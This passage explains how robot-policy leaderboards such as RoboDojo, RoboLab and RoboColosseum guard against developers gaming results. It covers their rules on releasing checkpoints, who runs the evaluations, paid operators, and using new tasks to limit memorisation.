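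Verified entries in RoboDojo must report simulation results over three random seeds and cover all three types of robot. Developers have to release the checkpoint, code and configuration, and the evaluation videos also become public. The release closes a gap in RoboArena's design, which let developers swap policies between comparisons. RoboDojo also lets developers appeal against marks they consider wrong. They have little reason to report errors in their own favour, but rivals can look for these in the videos.

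Companies that keep their models secret can't get a verified RoboDojo result. Teams may still use RoboDojo privately, and results without a released checkpoint appear separately. Under these rules, GPT-6 Astra could only be an unverified entry, because OpenAI keeps its weights private. Understanding Robots notes that RoboDojo and similar leaderboards list hardly any models from the leading American robotics companies. The main exception is π0.5, whose weights Physical Intelligence released. Requiring openness makes the results more trustworthy but leaves out some of the policies buyers would most like to compare.

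NVIDIA staff run the evaluations for RoboLab. The blog post on leaderboards calls this close to a gold standard and says it makes the benchmark impossible to game. In-house runs do prevent tampering with results, but they can't stop a developer from practising on the tasks, which are public. They also require trust in NVIDIA, which enters its own models. NVIDIA's newest model was in first place when the blog post appeared, but by mid-November ten other policies ranked above it on the company's leaderboard, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. RoboDojo, by contrast, bars companies from funding or operating its official evaluations.

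RoboColosseum's paid operators have no policies of their own to promote. If all 30 worked for the full six weeks, they provided 180 weeks of labour and averaged about 32 comparisons each per week, for a total of 5,699. Volunteers cost the organisers far less but need some other reward, which on RoboArena was more testing for their own policies. Paying operators also means that readers have to trust the project that employs them.

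New tasks are the most direct defence against memorisation, and people can invent them easily, but running them on real robots is slow. According to Understanding Robots, the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to complete 160 trials of GPT-6 Astra and another general model on six robots, or about 18 trials per robot per day. New simulated tasks are easier to run, and NVIDIA designed RoboLab to produce them quickly, but each one still needs a correct success condition.

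New tasks also make it harder to measure progress. If success rates rise from one month to the next, the policies may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. Ratings from pairwise comparisons don't solve this, because they only measure policies relative to each other. The organisers can make the two months comparable by testing some of the same policies in both. The checkpoints must be identical, which is easier to guarantee for a public one such as π0.5 than for a model that its developer can update at any time.
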